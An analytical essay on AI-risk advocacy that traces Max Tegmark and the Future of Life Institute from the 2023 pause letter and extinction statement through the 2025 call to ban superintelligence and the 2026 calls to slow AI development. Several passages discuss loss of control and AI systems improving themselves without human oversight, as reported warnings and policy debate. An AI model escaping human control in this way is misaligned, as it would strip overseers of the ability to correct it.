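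Tegmark compared the situation with 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago. Leading physicists "really freaked out", Tegmark said, because the biggest obstacle to a bomb was gone and the rest would take only a few years. The first test came in July 1945. He saw models that can pass for human in conversation as the same kind of warning about losing control of AI.

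The physicists, however, knew roughly what they still needed, which was enough uranium or plutonium and a way to bring it together fast. Nobody has a similar theory for estimating how far a fluent chatbot is from an uncontrollable one. The comparison works better as a point about time. If the last steps might take three years and an international agreement takes ten, governments can't wait for proof.

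Tegmark blamed the delay on industry, which he compared to the tobacco industry. He said the first articles linking smoking to lung cancer came out in 1955 and regulation took until 1980 because companies worked so hard to distract people. His dates are off, since major studies appeared in 1950 and the United States required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966. But the tobacco industry did spend years casting doubt on the science.

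The bigger problem is that tobacco companies denied the danger, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement warning of it. Tegmark's "galaxy-brained" reply depends on this difference. If the companies wanted to distract the world from extinction, it was odd for their leaders to start by signing a warning about it. He could say that the leaders meant what they signed while their lobbyists protected the business. That would fit the race to the bottom, but it would also mean the signatures were a poor guide to what the companies would do.

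Tegmark was right that the agenda had widened. The UK government planned the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, around misuse and loss of control. Three of the four risk sessions in its programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered society, including elections, bias and inequality.

Participants in the session on loss of control even discussed FLI's remedy, a pause. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they thought current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They suggested that governments might consider restrictions, or "potentially even a pause", in some aspects of frontier AI development.

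The hosts in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) quoted Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean national security official, who wanted leaders to discuss AI's risks and benefits "in a balanced manner". According to Hern, only one of three high-level groups dealt directly with safety, and it covered subjects from privacy breaches to catastrophe.

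It is much less clear that industry lobbying caused the change. Tegmark told Hern it was what he had predicted, but that is not evidence of who caused it. Others had been pushing in the same direction. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups had panned Bletchley, partly because it concentrated on speculative risks rather than existing harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in the scientific journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The South Korean government also openly said it wanted a broader agenda.

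The Seoul summit also produced something close to a conditional pause. Sixteen companies promised to define unacceptable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. The promise was voluntary, so if Tegmark is right about the race to the bottom, the companies would find it hardest to keep when it mattered.

Tegmark's complaint mirrors his critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms.

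So individuals can worry about both, but summits have a fixed number of sessions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Which text changed opinion?

The effect of either text is hard to isolate because so much else happened that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, about a week before the date on FLI's pause letter. Hinton's departure from Google made headlines on 1 May, and Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May. The extinction statement came two weeks after that hearing, so it can't have prompted it. The pause letter may have helped, and Gary Marcus, who had signed it, testified beside Altman, but senators had also been watching ChatGPT spread for months.

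Media studies don't separate these causes. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that the share of AI coverage using language of warning tripled after ChatGPT's release, but the 2024 study compares only the periods before and after that release. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The interval between those surveys includes everything from GPT-4's release to the extinction statement.

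Fear of extinction from AI was common before either text. AI Impacts, which collects surveys on AI, lists an early 2023 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat. In April, after the pause letter, YouGov found 46 per cent concerned that AI could end the human race. The surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, but there is no sign that it surged.

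The extinction statement allows a better comparison, because two pollsters asked the same questions in April and in the first week of June, days after the statement. YouGov's neutral question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development got 57 per cent support in April and 56 per cent in June, as reported in its *Views on AI* (2023). Jamie Elsey and David Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, asked how much people worried about AI in daily life. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 per cent would mean no change.

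A week may have been too short for the statement to affect public opinion, but YouGov found no lasting rise in concern afterwards either. The share of respondents concerned that AI could end the human race was 43 per cent in November 2023, 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June 2025.

When pollsters showed people the extinction statement, 55 per cent agreed with it in YouGov's June poll and 59 per cent in Elsey and Moss's. But Elsey and Moss also estimated that, in their daily lives, 68 per cent of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both texts. The researchers also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, and those about existential risk did worst at making people want to act, while those about jobs and children did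 best.

Tegmark told Semafor that two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and that politicians only had to listen to voters instead of lobbyists. Most people did support a pause, but politicians can safely ignore opinions that voters don't care much about, which is a problem for Tegmark's political hopes.

The polls are a weaker test of Tegmark's main claim. He said the letter made people feel safe expressing a worry they already had, and a poll of private opinion could miss that completely. A better survey would have asked AI researchers, before and after each text, how many of their colleagues they thought were worried, but none of these pollsters reported asking this. The best evidence for Tegmark's claim is that prominent people spoke up in the following weeks, though Hinton, for one, had his own reasons for doing so.

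The pause letter may also have done harm. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the company Inflection AI, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, supported FLI's new call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, but wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the pause letter had weakened the "superior" extinction statement. He had refused to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed, a reaction he now considered a mistake. For years, he wrote, opponents had used the letter to attack anyone who worried about advanced AI, by claiming that such people must have wanted a pause in 2023.

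People did confuse the two texts. Even Hern listed Hinton among the pause letter's signatories, though Hinton had signed only the extinction statement. But Mowshowitz offered no measure of the damage, and CAIS still won over Altman, Hassabis and Amodei two months after the letter. The letter may even have helped by making the extinction statement, a single sentence with no demands, look moderate. The polls also suggest that Mowshowitz's club would work mainly on people in technology and policy, since most of the public liked the idea of a pause.

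## From the extinction statement to a proposed ban on superintelligence, 2025–2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published another public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is about thirty words long. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it.

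Both conditions have to hold, so neither scientists nor the public could end the ban alone. FLI did not explain who would measure either condition, how large a majority makes a consensus, or which public counts. The scientific condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because researchers would have to agree that a superintelligence will be safe before anyone has built one, relying on theory and evidence from weaker systems.

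The ban's scope is also unclear. In the preamble, FLI described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) instead wrote "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that a system might reach years earlier. The pause letter's threshold was crude, but it referred to an existing system, GPT-4.

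In some ways FLI was asking for less than in 2023. According to the announcement, the signers did not want to slow AI in general, and wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This is an odd description of a "prohibition", though the approval rules for medicines, which Tegmark wanted to copy, also ban products until they are approved.

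The organisers told TIME that they had started a new campaign because superintelligence might arrive in as little as one to two years.

### The same preamble with a different ending

FLI borrowed the form and some of the wording of the extinction statement for its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both preambles introduce a "succinct statement" and give its purpose as "common knowledge". In 2023 CAIS wanted people to know how many experts and public figures took AI's most severe risks seriously, and in 2025 FLI wanted them to know how many opposed "a rush to superintelligence".

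People find it easier to admit to a worry when it is common knowledge that others share it. Common knowledge of opposition could have a more political effect, because a senator who proposes a ban can see in advance who will support it. But to stop, companies would need confidence that their rivals will stop too, and a long list of people who don't build AI can't give them that confidence.

Extinction also became less prominent. It was the whole subject of the 2023 sentence, but the new preamble puts it last in a list that starts with economic obsolescence and includes lost freedoms, lost dignity and national security. FLI opened with the benefits of AI, which Hassabis had found missing from the extinction statement.

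The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in its newsletter that its 2023 statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter to demand a specific policy on a clear timetable. The new text, it wrote, expressed a consensus and also called for action. Tegmark did not mention the extinction statement when he discussed the new one with the public radio programme The World, or in the remarks quoted in O'Brien's (2025) *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The closest he came was telling O'Brien that in the past it had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds", and that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream".

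### Who signed, and who signed again

The new names support Tegmark's description. They included:

- the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
- Prince Harry and Meghan, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson

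O'Brien saw the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters while the White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. Many of these came from a public petition, and an earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 names from the campaign group Ekō.

Hinton's and Altman's signatures on the 2023 CAIS statement were some evidence that the danger was real, because both knew the technology and Altman had a commercial reason to play the danger down. Bannon's signature on the later list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence had spread well beyond computer science and across party lines, though it is no evidence about what AI will do. The spread of opposition probably matters more for passing a law.

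Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both the extinction statement and the call for a ban. In 2023 Hinton had called a pause unrealistic and stopping development infeasible. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found it easier to support a ban on something nobody had built yet. Wozniak signed the pause letter and the call for a ban, but not the extinction statement.

The heads of the major AI companies did not sign the call for a ban. Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, listed Altman, Amodei and Musk among the missing names, and found Altman's absence striking because he had signed earlier warnings. Hassabis was not among the signatories FLI publicised either. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign.

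The three best-known executives who signed the 2023 statement did not sign once the text contained a demand. This fits the suspicion that they had signed the extinction statement because it required nothing of them, but it fits equally well if they feared extinction and thought this particular ban was unworkable. Hassabis had already given reasons of that kind for rejecting a moratorium.

### A poll and a loose percentage

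FLI published a national poll alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

In the announcement, Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from a hundred, which counts everyone who was unsure or wanted only light rules as an opponent of the race. The 64 per cent figure, still a clear majority, is the relevant one for the ban.

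### Tegmark's argument in 2025

In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark began with a version of his rhino argument. Tigers are the ones in cages at the zoo, he said, because "intelligence gives power". He wanted people to think of superintelligence as a new species rather than a technology like the internet. Asked whether humans could just unplug it, he compared this to trying to unplug a heat-seeking missile chasing your plane.

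He then made a separate argument about consent. Altman had written that people should merge with machines, and Tegmark objected to a "tech bro in San Francisco" deciding this for his two-year-old son. He also said he would not want his son to become economically obsolete, even if the boy survived. Unlike the extinction statement, these objections would apply even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, which explains why FLI wanted public approval as well as scientific consensus.

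Tegmark told O'Brien that his plan for getting a law was to "stigmatize" the race until the US government stepped in. He now wanted companies to be embarrassed about what they were building, whereas in 2023 he had wanted people to stop being embarrassed about their worry. He again cited human cloning as a precedent, saying that people had stigmatised and then banned it even though it could have made a lot of money.

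Cloning was a much easier case because few people wanted a clone and everyone could tell what one was. A company could reach superintelligence through a series of products, each of which looks like a slightly better version of a tool that millions of people already use. It is unclear at what point in that series the stigma would start.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work, and worried about what enforcing it would require. Tegmark replied on X that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair answer to the complaint about missing details but, as Ball pointed out, it is less helpful on enforcement. A country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing, but a ban on superintelligence fails if a single developer anywhere ignores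 it.

Tegmark also gave two different accounts of the executives. He told O'Brien that he empathised with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". He told The World that the chief executives he knew usually said in private that superintelligence was inevitable, and so dangerous that "only I can do it safely". An executive who believes this, unlike one who is merely stuck, might well fight a law that stops everybody, because it would stop him too. If what Tegmark told The World is typical, he was too generous to these leaders in 2023, when he reported that many of them privately wanted a pause.

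### From company policy to law

By early 2026 FLI was describing Tegmark as its founder and chair, and Aguirre had become president and chief executive. Most of the institute's statements that year therefore came from Aguirre.

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing AI that kills people without meaningful human control. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he also wrote that people's safety and rights must not depend on what any company decides for itself, and asked lawmakers to put the red lines into law. He was applying his 2023 view to a case where he thought the companies had behaved well, and he still wanted a law because a company can change its policy.

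In March FLI and a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI presented it as a choice between AI that replaces people and concentrates power, and AI that helps people and protects their dignity. This framing moved further from extinction and closer to the everyday concerns that had done best in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes an FLI poll in which more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely US voters backed human oversight of AI. FLI asked them to choose between opposing statements, which can produce lopsided results when one option sounds reckless.

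### The signatory companies ask for brakes

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that the company proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted Anthropic's condition that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree. Anthropic, itself a competitor, was describing what Tegmark calls a race to the bottom.

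The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's warning linked it to the institute's own pause letter, quoting the letter's questions and noting that nobody had heeded it. The *Statement* did not mention the extinction statement, although Amodei had signed that text and not the pause letter. Aguirre wrote that companies were recognising "both publicly and privately" that slowing some kinds of development was crucial.

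In July, staff at the leading companies published a more cautious letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* listed senior signatories including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several co-founders of Anthropic. At least two signatories, the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, had also signed the extinction statement. The letter's request was much weaker than FLI's ban, but it addressed the problem Ball had raised, since governments can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to check.

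By mid-September Altman and Musk had publicly agreed with Anthropic's call to slow down, according to a headline on the Italian news site Zazoom.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei took the request to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quoted Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked for common testing standards, ways to verify what models can do, and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Both men went well beyond the sentence they had signed in 2023 by telling governments to act, and Amodei also suggested how.

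Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls at the UN but wanted much tougher rules:

- licences that companies must obtain both before developing a system and before releasing it
- criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself
- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

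The US government rejected even the milder version. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who warn about global warming. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models, which would make any later ban harder to enforce. In 2023 Tegmark had expected governments to cooperate once they understood that everybody could lose the race. They had since heard that warning from the people leading AI development, but neither the US nor China, the two governments that matter most, offered to slow down.

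At the end of October Tegmark gave an interview to the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera. Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that he considered AI already out of control, called Musk and Altman prisoners of the same race, and urged governments and international institutions to intervene. In November he discussed rogue swarms of AI bots on FLI's podcast.

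Tegmark's account of Altman had barely changed since 2023, but the evidence for it was better. Altman had now publicly asked for outside limits, as one would expect of a trapped executive. But OpenAI was still building more powerful models, and asking the Security Council for rules is fairly safe when the United States can veto them. A better test would be whether Altman supports a binding American law that delays one of his own models.
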